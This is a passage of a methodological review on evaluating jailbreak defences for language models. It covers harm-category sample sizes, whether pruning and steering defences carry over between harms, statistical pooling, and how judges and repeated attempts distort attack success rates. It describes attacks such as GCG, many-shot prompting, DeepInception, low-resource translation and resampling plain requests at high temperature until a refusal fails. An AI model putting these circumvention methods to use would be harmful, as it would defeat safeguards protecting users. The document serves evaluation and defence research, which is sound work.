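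Equal quotas stop a common harm from dominating the overall score and make the pooled rate equal to the category average, but they do not make small categories informative. Cutting the 200 common-harm prompts in the example to ten would balance the set, but it would discard 190 useful prompts and leave the privacy result as uncertain as before. A quota also pressures authors to pad a difficult category with near-duplicates. A minimum category size, such as StrongREJECT's 50, does not require discarding any prompts.

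Merging sparse categories requires no new prompts, but it changes what the results mean. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) started with 19 categories and dropped espionage (18 prompts) and tax evasion (26) because they had too few prompts for stable results. By that standard, every category in JailbreakBench and the MLCommons jailbreak test would be too small. The study then merged five other sparse categories into larger ones. Putting weapons and explosives under violence is easy to defend, but the study also put self-harm under hate speech. Those two differ in who is at risk and in what a good answer looks like, since a person considering self-harm needs support as well as a refusal. A defence could improve on one and get worse on the other while the merged category showed no change.

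Merging categories is safest when a team decides on the groups before seeing the results and publishes each prompt's original label. Other researchers can then separate self-harm from hate speech again, or combine the few self-harm prompts with those from another study.

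## Whether results in one harm category carry over to another

JailbreakBench has only ten privacy requests, but a team that uses it also gets results for 90 requests about other harms. Those results are evidence about privacy only if the defence works in much the same way for every harm. Researchers can test this by building a defence using data on one harm and then attacking the model with requests about another. In the experiments below, the protection usually carried over, but the remaining attack success rate sometimes differed a lot between harms.

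### Pruning weights found from a single harm

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad and colleagues (2026) looked for the weights that a model needs in order to write a harmful answer. They first disabled a model's refusals and had it answer requests from AdvBench. They then gave every weight a score:

S = W × ∂L/∂W

L is the loss, which is high when the model assigns the harmful answer a low probability, and ∂L/∂W is the rate at which L rises as the weight W increases. The product of W and ∂L/∂W estimates how much the loss would fall if W were set to zero. A weight of 0.5 with a rate of −0.04 scores −0.02, so removing it would raise the loss by about 0.02 and make the harmful answer less probable. A weight of −0.3 with the same rate scores +0.012, so the method keeps it, because removing it would make the harmful answer more probable.

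They scored the weights again on ordinary instructions, this time ignoring the sign, and protected the ones that mattered most for those instructions. They then removed the unprotected weights that contributed most to harmful answers, which made up 0.0005% to 0.001% of the model, or 40,000 to 80,000 of its 8 billion weights. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* removed about 3%, a share at least 3,000 times as large.

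Orgad and colleagues tested carry-over between five harms: malware, physical harm, privacy violation, hate speech and adult content. They found the weights using requests about one harm, then tested them on another. To go from malware to privacy, for example, they found the weights using only AdvBench requests that concerned malware and not privacy, and they removed malware requests from the privacy test. A request for a program that steals personal data, which concerns both harms, would therefore be excluded from both sets. The test requests came from a different dataset, HEx-PHI, which supplied 150 prompts across the five harms, or about 30 each.

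The test disabled the model's refusals and supplied the opening words of a harmful answer for it to continue, so a general rise in caution can't easily explain the results. A classifier scored each answer from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully harmful and useful).

In almost every pairing, removing the weights identified from one harm category substantially reduced harmful answers in the other. Removing the malware weights, for example, also weakened the model's ability to produce hate speech, instructions for physical harm and adult content. The malware and physical harm weights overlapped considerably, but neither set overlapped much with the weights for answering trivia questions. In a separate control, removing the same number of randomly chosen weights of similar size had almost no effect.

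This is good evidence that different harms depend partly on the same weights. It is weaker evidence for the claim, in the abstract of another version of the paper, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, that the weights are "general across harm types". With 30 prompts per harm, the test can show a large fall in each category, but it can't show that the falls were equal. If the average score ended at 0.10 for one harm and 0.25 for another, the difference could be due to chance.

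A harm category also needs enough prompts to supply the weights. Orgad and colleagues ran a pairing only when at least 50 requests remained for finding weights, because smaller sets often damaged the model's general abilities. A team with ten privacy prompts could use them to test a defence built from malware prompts, but would have too few to build a defence from them.

The result may also depend on how developers trained the model. With refusals disabled and trivia accuracy allowed to fall by at most five points, pruning based on all of AdvBench reduced the harmfulness score by 82% in Llama 3.1 8B and by 91% to 95% in two Qwen 2.5 models. It reduced the score by only 12% in Mistral-7B Instruct v0.3, which had no explicit safety training. In OLMo 3 7B, the reduction was 38.5% for the supervised fine-tuned version and 83.1% for the later DPO version. Si and colleagues' comparison of pruning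 with DPO used an earlier version of the same Mistral model, so their results for one harm may not apply to others.

Carry-over can also extend to harmless subjects. Orgad and colleagues asked models for ordinary financial advice, a subject close to some requests that models learn to refuse. Llama refused 2.3% of these questions before pruning and 70.1% afterwards. The two Qwen models still answered most of them after pruning, but 73% of the smaller one's replies now included an apology. A team that relies on carry-over between harms should therefore check over-refusal in several subjects.

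A defence that works across harm categories may not work across attacks. On Llama, pruning cut the average harmfulness score from 0.281 to 0.002 under GCG, but only from 0.425 to 0.239 when attackers filled the prompt with 256 invented examples of the model complying.

### Five harms in a vision-language model

A vision-language model accepts images as well as text, and adding an image to a harmful request often makes the model more likely to comply. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, built a defence that partly cancels the image's effect on the model's activations. It changes no weights and works in four steps:

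1. The researchers average the activations for requests that got a harmful answer, and subtract the average for requests that the model refused. Scaled to length 1, the result is the "jailbreak direction".
2. For each new prompt, the program runs the model with and without the image. The difference between the two sets of activations is the shift that the image causes.
3. It measures how much of this shift lies along the jailbreak direction.
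4. If that part is more than 20% of the length of the whole shift, the program subtracts it before the model begins its answer.

If the shift has length 5 and its component along the jailbreak direction has length 2, the share is 40%. The program subtracts those 2 units and leaves the rest of the image's effect in place. On HADES, a set of harmful requests with images, this reduced the ASR of the open model LLaVA-1.5-7B from 84.9% to 12.4%. Subtracting the same amount along a random direction reduced it only to 84.2%.

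HADES covers five harm categories. Wei and colleagues estimated a separate direction for each category from 50 successful attacks and 50 refusals, then tested it on the other four. They compared the results with those for the general direction, which they had estimated from all of HADES.

| Harm tested | ASR, no defence | ASR, direction from another harm | ASR, general direction |
|---|---|---|---|
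| Animal harm | 76.7% | 3.8% to 6.4% | 4.0% |
| Financial harm | 90.7% | 19.8% to 25.4% | 23.3% |
| Privacy violations | 85.3% | 10.9% to 13.8% | 11.3% |
| Self-harm | 80.0% | 7.6% to 10.6% | 8.7% |
| Violence | 92.0% | 13.0% to 15.2% | 14.0% |

Each direction derived from a single harm gave an ASR within 1.8 points of the general direction's, averaged over the other four harms. The largest gap for any single pair was 3.5 points, where the privacy direction did better than the general one on financial harm (19.8% against 23.3%). For this defence, the choice of harm used to supply the examples makes little difference.

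The remaining success rates under the general direction, however, range from 4.0% for animal harm to 23.3% for financial harm. The percentages for that direction are all consistent with 150 tests per harm. If that was the sample size, the Wilson intervals are 1.8% to 8.5% for animal harm and 17.3% to 30.7% for financial harm, so chance can't explain the difference. Someone who had tested only the other four harms would have seen an average success rate of 9.5% and might have expected about the same for financial harm, where the measured rate was more than twice as high.

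Carry-over was also easier to achieve here than it would be in many comparisons, because every request used the same kind of attack and the defence targets the image's effect on the activations, which may have little to do with the harm requested. The test covered one small, fairly old model, and its five harms did not include discrimination or hate speech.

### Safety training on one topic or on six

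Alignment tuning might carry over less well, because developers choose which harmful requests the model learns to refuse. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found that DPO training lowered ASRs on topics left out of the training. They also trained models on requests from one, two, four or six topics, with training sets of several sizes, and tested them on the same three unseen topics. Adding topics lowered the ASR in some cases, but they report no significant gain, and the number of training examples had a stronger effect.

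If a model learned to refuse only requests that resembled its training examples, training on six topics should have helped more than training on one, because six topics are more likely to include one that resembles the test topics. Variety had only a small effect, which supports the idea that refusal carries over between harm categories. It also suggests that a team with a fixed budget would gain more from collecting more examples than from covering every harm.

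This result doesn't show that safety training on one harm is enough by itself. The models had already had safety training, so the extra examples on a single topic may have strengthened refusals they had learned earlier for many harms. To rule this out, a team would have to start with a model that had no safety training, teach it to refuse every harm except one, and then test it on the one left out.

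The experiment also can't show whether a model trained without examples of violence or hate would remain vulnerable on those topics, because it tested neither. More varied training examples may still bring a modest gain, especially on one of the three test topics. Some of the carry-over could be a broader reluctance to answer, and testing harmless requests on the same topics would help detect this.

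However, safety training can protect unevenly even within a single category, as MiJaBench's gaps of up to 42 points between groups targeted by hate speech suggest. Whether results carry over probably also depends on the type of defence. If pruning makes a jailbreak template less distracting, as Hasan and colleagues think, the benefit should be similar whatever the template contains. But a filter that sorts text into a fixed list of harms could easily miss one that isn't on the list.

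### How partial pooling borrows evidence

Partial pooling is a statistical compromise between estimating every category separately and merging them all. It moves each category's estimate towards the average for all categories, more strongly when the category has few prompts.

The simplest version starts with a prior, which is an assumption about the category's ASR before anyone looks at its own results. Suppose the other categories suggest an ASR of μ, and that this information is worth n₀ prompts. If x of the category's n prompts succeed, the pooled estimate is:

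pooled ASR = (x + n₀μ) / (n + n₀)

The formula adds n₀ imaginary prompts to the real ones and counts a share μ of them as successes. With a prior of n₀ = 10 and μ = 20%, it adds ten prompts and two successes. If 3 of 5 real attacks succeed, the pooled estimate is (3 + 2) / (5 + 10), or 33%, instead of 60%. If 30 of 100 succeed, it is (30 + 2) / (100 + 10), or 29%, barely below the observed 30%.

| Successful attacks | ASR from the category alone (95% interval) | Pooled ASR (95% interval) |
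|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% (0% to 31%) | 10% (1% to 26%) |
| 3 of 5 | 60% (15% to 95%) | 33% (13% to 58%) |
| 30 of 100 | 30% (21% to 40%) | 29% (21% to 38%) |

The middle column gives Clopper-Pearson intervals. The pooled intervals are Bayesian and take their prior from other categories instead of treating all rates as equally likely. Pooling makes the interval for the five-prompt category much narrower, but the narrower interval is only as trustworthy as the prior.

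The value of n₀ should depend on how much the true rates differ between harms. If those rates have a variance of v, then:

n₀ = μ(1 − μ) / v − 1

If the average is 20% and the standard deviation between harms is 12 percentage points, the prior carries as much weight as about ten prompts (0.16 / 0.0144 − 1). If the standard deviation is only 4 points, it carries as much weight as 99 prompts, and 3 successes in 5 would give a pooled estimate of 22%. A team would estimate both the average and the standard deviation from its own categories. That works poorly with only four or five categories, so a careful analysis also allows for uncertainty in the prior's weight, n₀.

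Data from other harm categories can therefore help only up to a point. Ten thousand prompts on violence and malware would give precise ASRs for those harms, but if ASRs typically differ by 12 points from one harm to another, all of that data is only about as useful for estimating the privacy ASR as ten privacy prompts.

When comparing two defences, it usually makes more sense to pool the difference in ASR between them than to pool each defence's ASR. The experiments on carry-over mainly support this. In Wei and colleagues' test, the defence worked for every harm, even though the remaining ASRs varied almost sixfold. A team could reasonably use results on other harms as evidence that a defence also helps with privacy, but would still be unsure how many privacy attacks would succeed.

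### When one category differs from the rest

Pooling assumes that, before seeing the results, the team has no particular reason to expect one category to differ from the others. If one does differ, pooling can hide the difference, most easily when that category has few samples.

To illustrate the danger with Wei and colleagues' results, suppose they had tested only ten prompts for financial harm and 150 for each of the other four harms. The ASRs for those four harms average 9.5%, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points after subtracting the variation expected from chance. By the formula above, this gives the prior the weight of about 68 prompts. At the true rate of about 23%, the most likely result for financial harm is two successes in ten, and the pooled estimate would then be (2 + 6.5) / 78, or 11%. Pooling would have roughly halved the apparent risk for the harm where the most attacks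 succeeded despite the defence.

One check is to predict each category's result from the others and see whether the actual result is surprising. In this example, the prediction for ten prompts is about one success, but two or more would occur about a quarter of the time, so nothing would look wrong. With 45 prompts, financial harm would probably show about ten successes. Under the prediction from the other four harms, that many or more would occur only about 3% of the time, which is a good reason to examine financial harm separately instead of pooling it.

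Repeating the calculation with a weaker prior also helps. If the prior is worth ten prompts instead of 68, two successes in ten give a pooled ASR of about 15% instead of 11%. When the choice between two defences depends on which prior a team uses, the category has too few prompts to settle it. Publishing the raw counts beside the pooled estimates lets readers check this.

Teams can avoid some mistakes by deciding in advance which harm categories to pool. In the MLCommons test, for example, privacy results would be safer to pool with those for hate and defamation, where the text itself is also the harm, than with those for violent crimes. If a mistake about privacy would be serious, though, the team should write more privacy prompts instead of relying on pooling.

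## How judges and repeated attempts change the result

More privacy prompts would narrow the interval around an ASR, but they would not correct a judge that labels harmless answers as harmful. They also would not make it fair to compare a defence tested with one attempt per request to one tested with 50. These errors can be far larger than the sampling error in a thinly sampled category. In one recent test, one judge put an attack's success rate at 96.0% and another put the same attack's at 2.7%.

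### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing two ASRs can show which system is safer only if the quantities behind them are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each ASR measures its quantity accurately (measurement validity).

An ASR estimates the true success rate over a wider population of requests. This true rate is called the estimand. To define the estimand, a team needs a threat model that specifies which responses count as harmful, which requests an attacker is likely to make, and what knowledge and resources the attacker has. The team also needs a rule for combining several attempts at a request into one result.

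An actual test uses a judge in place of the ideal definition of harm and a list of prompts in place of the population of requests. A comparison can fail in two ways. If one team counts a request as jailbroken when any of 50 attempts works and another allows only one attempt, they are estimating different quantities, and even a perfect judge would not make their results comparable. If both allow one attempt but the judge misclassifies one model's answers, they are estimating the same quantity, but the measurements are wrong.

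### 392 attempts against one

A 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues makes a comparison that fails the first condition. The paper introduced an attack called Generation Exploitation, which leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. It reported an ASR of 89% on Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for GCG, and concluded that the new attack was more effective.

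The model gave one final response per request for GCG, but 392 for Generation Exploitation (eight under each of 49 settings), from which a scoring model picked the most promising. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, 392 attempts would produce at least one success 98% of the time. The gap between 89% and 31% therefore can't show which attack is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test that would also give GCG 392 chances, using the strings it produces during its search.

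They then checked whether the settings mattered. They put 100 plain requests to two sizes of Llama 2 and collected 49 responses to each request under each setting. With one response per request, the ASR stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures (temperature is the main control on randomness). When a request counted as a success if any of its 49 responses succeeded, the ASR rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made success less likely for many requests, but gave more requests a small chance of success where they had almost none before. This barely changed the average, but a small chance of success on each response becomes a much larger chance of at least one success in 49.

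A 2024 study by Chu and colleagues had a similar problem. They gave 17 jailbreak methods about 50 attempts per request but tried the plain requests only once. When Chouldechova and colleagues put the plain requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each at a high temperature, 83% succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 methods had reached 88% on that model, and most of the others were below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but repeating the plain requests seems to have worked better than most of the jailbreaks.

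### How attempts add up

If every attempt at a request has the same chance of success, p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is:

P(success within K) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that if each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 60% over 90 attempts and 98% over 400.

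The formula applies to one request at a time, and using an average ASR in it can give badly wrong answers. Luo and Han tested six models on JailbreakBench's 100 plain requests, with several limits on the number of attempts. The last column below shows the formula's prediction for 80 attempts if every request had the same chance of success, with that chance estimated from the result for five attempts.

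| Model | 5 attempts | 15 | 36 | 80 | Predicted for 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 58% | 83% | 94% | 98% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46% | 56% | 63% | 67% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 7% | 7% | 8% | 11% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5% | 5% | 6% | 9% | 56% |
| Llama 2 | 4% | 7% | 9% | 9% | 48% |

GPT-4o's rate hardly rose because it readily answered a few requests and refused most of the others every time. Vicuna had some chance of answering almost any request.

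The number of attempts can therefore change which defence looks better. Suppose a pruned model has a 5% chance of failing on each attempt at any request, while a tuned model always fails on 10% of requests and never on the rest. With one attempt per request, the pruned model has an ASR of 5% and the tuned model 10%. With 50 attempts, the pruned model's ASR is 92% and the tuned model's is still 10%. A team worried about persistent attackers should prefer the tuned model, but the pruned one would look better in a test with one attempt per request.

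Nguyen and colleagues found a reversal of this kind between two attacks on Vicuna. One repeatedly rewrites the request, and the other, DeepInception, places it inside layers of fiction. In the original set-up, rewriting succeeded on 64% of requests and DeepInception on 32%. When each attack could produce at most five responses, rewriting fell to 16% and DeepInception rose to 66%. The change also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

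### How far judges disagree

Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B, using 50 AdvBench requests chosen to avoid near-duplicates. They compared three judges. The first, keyword matching, counts any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The second is a classifier trained on people's preferences between answers. The third is a larger model, Qwen3-30B, which follows StrongREJECT's instructions to check for a refusal and rate how specific and convincing the answer is.

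| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive wording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

The low-resource attack translates a request into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and translates the answers back into English. It ranked first by keyword matching and by the classifier, but last by the model judge. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final Vicuna answers that a scoring model had selected and found that 31 only translated the request back. Such answers contain no refusal, so keyword matching counts them as successes.

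The model judge is more believable here, but its figures aren't the true rates either. Nguyen and colleagues had not validated it against human labels. The same model also wrote the persuasive prompts, which ranked first by its scores, so the judging was not fully independent of the attacks. No judge was always the strictest. For DeepInception, the classifier counted no successes, while the model judge counted 56 out of 150.

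Nguyen and colleagues also sent Llama 2 each of the 50 plain requests 100 times at an ordinary temperature. The ASR had been 0% under all three judges with a single attempt, but with 100 attempts it was 100% under keyword matching, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the model judge. An informal manual review put the rate at about 42%. Repeated requests therefore seem to have exposed real failures that a single attempt missed, but more than half of the successes counted by keyword matching were probably false. Some were incoherent text that happened to include words from the request.

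False alarms accumulate over attempts just as real successes do, so a judge that is rarely wrong about single answers can still greatly inflate the ASR. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and the model gives 50 harmless answers to each request, the formula above gives an ASR of 39.5%, although the true ASR is zero.

Judges also disagree when they score exactly the same responses. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JailMeter*, collected 330 responses from GPT-4o mini to 11 kinds of attack, leaving out explicit refusals. They labelled a response harmful only if it understood the request and answered it completely. Their percentages imply that 73 of the 330 met this standard, or 22.1%. The ASR each judge would report also follows from the published percentages:

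| Judge | Harmful responses flagged | Harmless responses flagged | ASR it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal list plus Llama Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| StrongREJECT's scoring method | 26% | 3% | 8% |
| HarmBench's fine-tuned classifier | 85% | 21% | 35% |
| JailbreakRadar's method | 99% | 91% | 92% |
| JailMeter | 95% | 2% | 22% |

JailbreakRadar is a later version of the comparison by Chu and colleagues. Its judge tends to count agreeable answers as successes even when they don't deliver what the attacker wanted.

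JailMeter leads partly because its designers also wrote the labelling standard, while Llama Guard detects violations of a safety policy. The test set was also unusually hard because it left out refusals. Even so, if two teams each used a different judge from this table, the difference between their ASRs could be almost entirely due to the judges.

### Correcting for a judge's errors

Let t be the share of harmful responses that a judge flags and f the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. If the true rate is α, the judge will on average report:

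A = tα + f(1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this equation to show that equally safe systems can get different ASRs. In their example, two systems each give harmful answers half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. If it flags 76% of harmful and 16% of harmless responses from the first system, but 90% and 30% from the second, the measured ASRs are 46% and 60%. Using the same judge for every defence is therefore not enough for a fair comparison.

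Solving the equation for α gives the standard correction, which epidemiologists call the Rogan-Gladen estimator and use for imperfect medical tests:

α = (A − f) / (t − f)

If a judge flags 90% of harmful responses and 5% of harmless ones, an observed ASR of 25% gives a corrected ASR of (0.25 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 23.5%.

The correction also magnifies sampling error, because it divides by t − f. For HarmBench's classifier in the table above, the standard error would be about 1.6 times as large. For JailbreakRadar's method, it would be about 12 times as large, so the corrected rate would be almost useless in a small category. Uncertainty in t and f widens the interval further.

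The MLCommons benchmark shows what can go wrong. Maple and colleagues report that their judge passed 16.4% of violating responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones, so t = 0.836 and f = 0.379. They do not apply the correction themselves. Applied to their overall rate under attack, 18.65%, it gives:

α = (0.1865 − 0.379) / (0.836 − 0.379) = −0.42

A true rate of −42% is impossible, and so is the −59% that results for plain requests, where the observed rate is 11.08%. A judge that flags 37.9% of safe responses should produce a rate of about 37.9% even if no response is harmful, but every rate that Maple and colleagues publish for a harm or attack category is lower. The judge must therefore have flagged far fewer safe responses in the benchmark than in the validation sample, at most about 18.65% under attack and 11.08% on plain requests.

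Chance alone is unlikely to explain this. The validation sample had 859 responses to 15 seed prompts. If half of them were safe and responses to the same seed had a correlation of 0.2, the interval around 37.9% would run from about 27% to 50%. Maple and colleagues also used this sample to choose the best judge, which would tend to make that judge's error rates look too low.

A likelier explanation is that the two sets contained different mixes of safe responses. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 2% of clear refusals and 50% of harmless answers that engage with the request. If clear refusals make up 25% of the safe responses in the validation sample and 80% in the benchmark, the judge wrongly flags 38% of safe responses in the sample but only 11.6% in the benchmark. The benchmark also used fewer models than the validation sample and included two attacks that the sample lacked. Errors in the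 human labels may have contributed too, since one person labelled most of the responses.

This uncertainty affects the Resilience Gap of 7.57 points. If the judge wrongly flagged the same share of safe responses with and without attacks, and missed 16.4% of harmful ones in both cases, the true gap would be between about 9 and 10 points. But if it wrongly flagged 5% of safe responses to plain requests and 13.2% under attack, the true rate of harmful responses would be about 7.7% in both cases, and the whole gap would come from judge error. Maple and colleagues say responses under attack are harder to judge, so some difference in error rates is plausible, but its size is unknown.

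They consider the judge stable enough for relative grades because the same judge grades every model. This reasoning holds for errors that affect all models equally, but they acknowledge that errors may vary with the model, the attack and the harm.

### Harms that are harder to judge

Judge errors that vary by harm can create false differences between categories. Suppose 10% of responses are harmful in each of two categories, violence and privacy, and the judge catches 85% of them in both. If the judge also wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses about violence and 15% of those about privacy, the measured rate of harmful responses will be 13% for violence and 22% for privacy. That 9-point difference is larger than the gap between any two harm categories under attack in the MLCommons results.

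Judges are likely to be more reliable for some harm categories than for others. A judge can often recognise instructions for violence from their content, but people disagree about what counts as stereotyping or hate speech. Whether an answer violates privacy depends on facts outside the text. An address may be public, invented, or real and private, and a judge that sees only the answer may not be able to tell which.

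MLCommons judges privacy responses only by a helpfulness score, which measures how much they help someone do the harm. When nine people rated the same 40 responses, their agreement was 0.88 on the final verdict but only 0.63 on the helpfulness score. Some disagreements on that three-level score would not change a verdict, but the privacy verdict depends on no other score. The human-labelled sample is also too small to measure errors by harm, because 15 seeds spread over 11 harms would give most harms only one or two.

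In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) compared six model judges on two groups of requests. The first group covered advice in regulated fields, such as finance, and automated decisions about people, while the second covered violence, crime and similar harms. Each judge rated the same answers in English and in five translations, so a consistent judge should have given the same verdict in every language.

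They measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha for whether a response was safe ranged from 0.37 to 0.80 for violence and related harms, and from 0.09 to 0.58 for regulated advice, leaving out one judge that gave the same verdict every time. They conclude that judges are less reliable on regulated advice.

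The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Alpha can be very low when nearly all verdicts are the same, even if a judge rarely changes its verdict. The judge with an alpha of 0.09 gave matching verdicts 98.7% of the time. Most of the answers about violence were refusals or standard warnings, which are easy to recognise in any language.

The disagreement between judges is more convincing. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of the regulated advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give it, while the other judges labelled much less of it unsafe. The judges applied different definitions of harm, so more human labels could not settle the disagreement until someone chose a definition. Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured consistency, not accuracy, and their two groups do not separate out discrimination or privacy.

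*Say It Differently* (2025) did compare judges with human labels. Its model judges were reliable on explicit harm, but GPT-4.1 missed more of the subtle cases, including persuasive misinformation. Misinformation was a weak category in both pruning experiments that reported results for it, so a judge that misses these cases could make a defence look better than it is in a category where it is weak.

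The prompts can also distort the results. In Chu and colleagues' test, plain requests about adult content had some of the highest success rates. Chouldechova and colleagues found that several of these requests asked for nothing harmful, such as advice on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts on political activities, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. When a prompt is harmless, a judge that correctly recognises a complete answer still counts it as a jailbreak.

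A team can measure judge errors in each harm category if it plans the human labelling around the categories. For *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), eight people labelled 2,869 responses, sampled to cover all ten of JailbreakBench's harm categories, every model and every type of attack. That averages about 287 responses per category, though each category's responses come from only ten harmful requests and their harmless counterparts.

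To estimate a false-alarm rate of 10% to within 5 percentage points, a team needs about 140 independent safe responses for each harm. It should also report errors separately for refusals and other safe responses. The study above counts refusals as safe responses and describes this as conservative, but refusals that are easy to judge usually lower the overall false-alarm rate and can hide a judge's difficulty with other safe responses.

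### Garbled answers from pruned models

Pruning can leave a model less able to write coherent text, which can make pruning look dangerous or protective depending on the judge. Keyword matching will count nonsense as a successful jailbreak because it contains no refusal, but a judge that counts only useful help as a jailbreak will mark it as safe.

This casts some doubt on the rise from 16% to 60% that Chhabra and Khalili found for Llama-2 after magnitude pruning, because they used a list of refusal phrases to judge responses. Some of the increase could be garbled text counted as success. Even the 16% may be too high, since Nguyen and colleagues, who also used a phrase list, found no successes in 50 AdvBench requests to a Llama 2 model of the same size. Differences in the lists or sampling settings may explain this. WANDA pruning damages ordinary text less, so garbled text probably has less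 effect on its smaller increases.

The opposite error probably helped give the broken model the lowest jailbreak rate in *Fewer Weights, More Problems*. Huang and colleagues also found that, under their strict standard, smaller unpruned models could have lower attack success rates than larger ones because the smaller models' answers to complicated attacks were incoherent or irrelevant.

Model judges can also mistake nonsense for harmful help. The classifier used for Generation Exploitation flagged some responses that contained only a marker for an unknown word or for the end of the text, and its developers had to filter them out. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that attacks that add strings of odd characters may confuse a model into inventing content, which judges then wrongly count as success. A pruned model might produce such responses more often than a tuned one.

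Suppose 10% of responses from both models are truly harmful and the judge catches 90% of them. If the judge also wrongly flags 2% of the tuned model's harmless responses but 15% of the pruned model's, because many of the pruned model's responses are garbled, the measured ASRs will be 10.8% and 22.5%. Adding prompts would only make this false difference more statistically significant.

A separate label for unusable answers would make the problem visible. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) gave its judges a third label, "Invalid", alongside safe and unsafe. Neither GPT-4o nor Claude Haiku 4.5 used it for any English response. Of about 315 Swahili responses each, GPT-4o labelled 94 invalid and Claude 71, so judges don't fully agree on what is unusable.

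The same study compared GPT-4o's labels with human labels on 300 responses. People labelled 136 of them unsafe, and GPT-4o labelled 150 unsafe. Similar totals don't show that a judge is accurate, because false alarms and missed harms can cancel out. To compare pruning and tuning, researchers would need to have people label a sample of responses from each version, without knowing which version produced them, and publish the judge's rates of false alarms and missed harms for each version.
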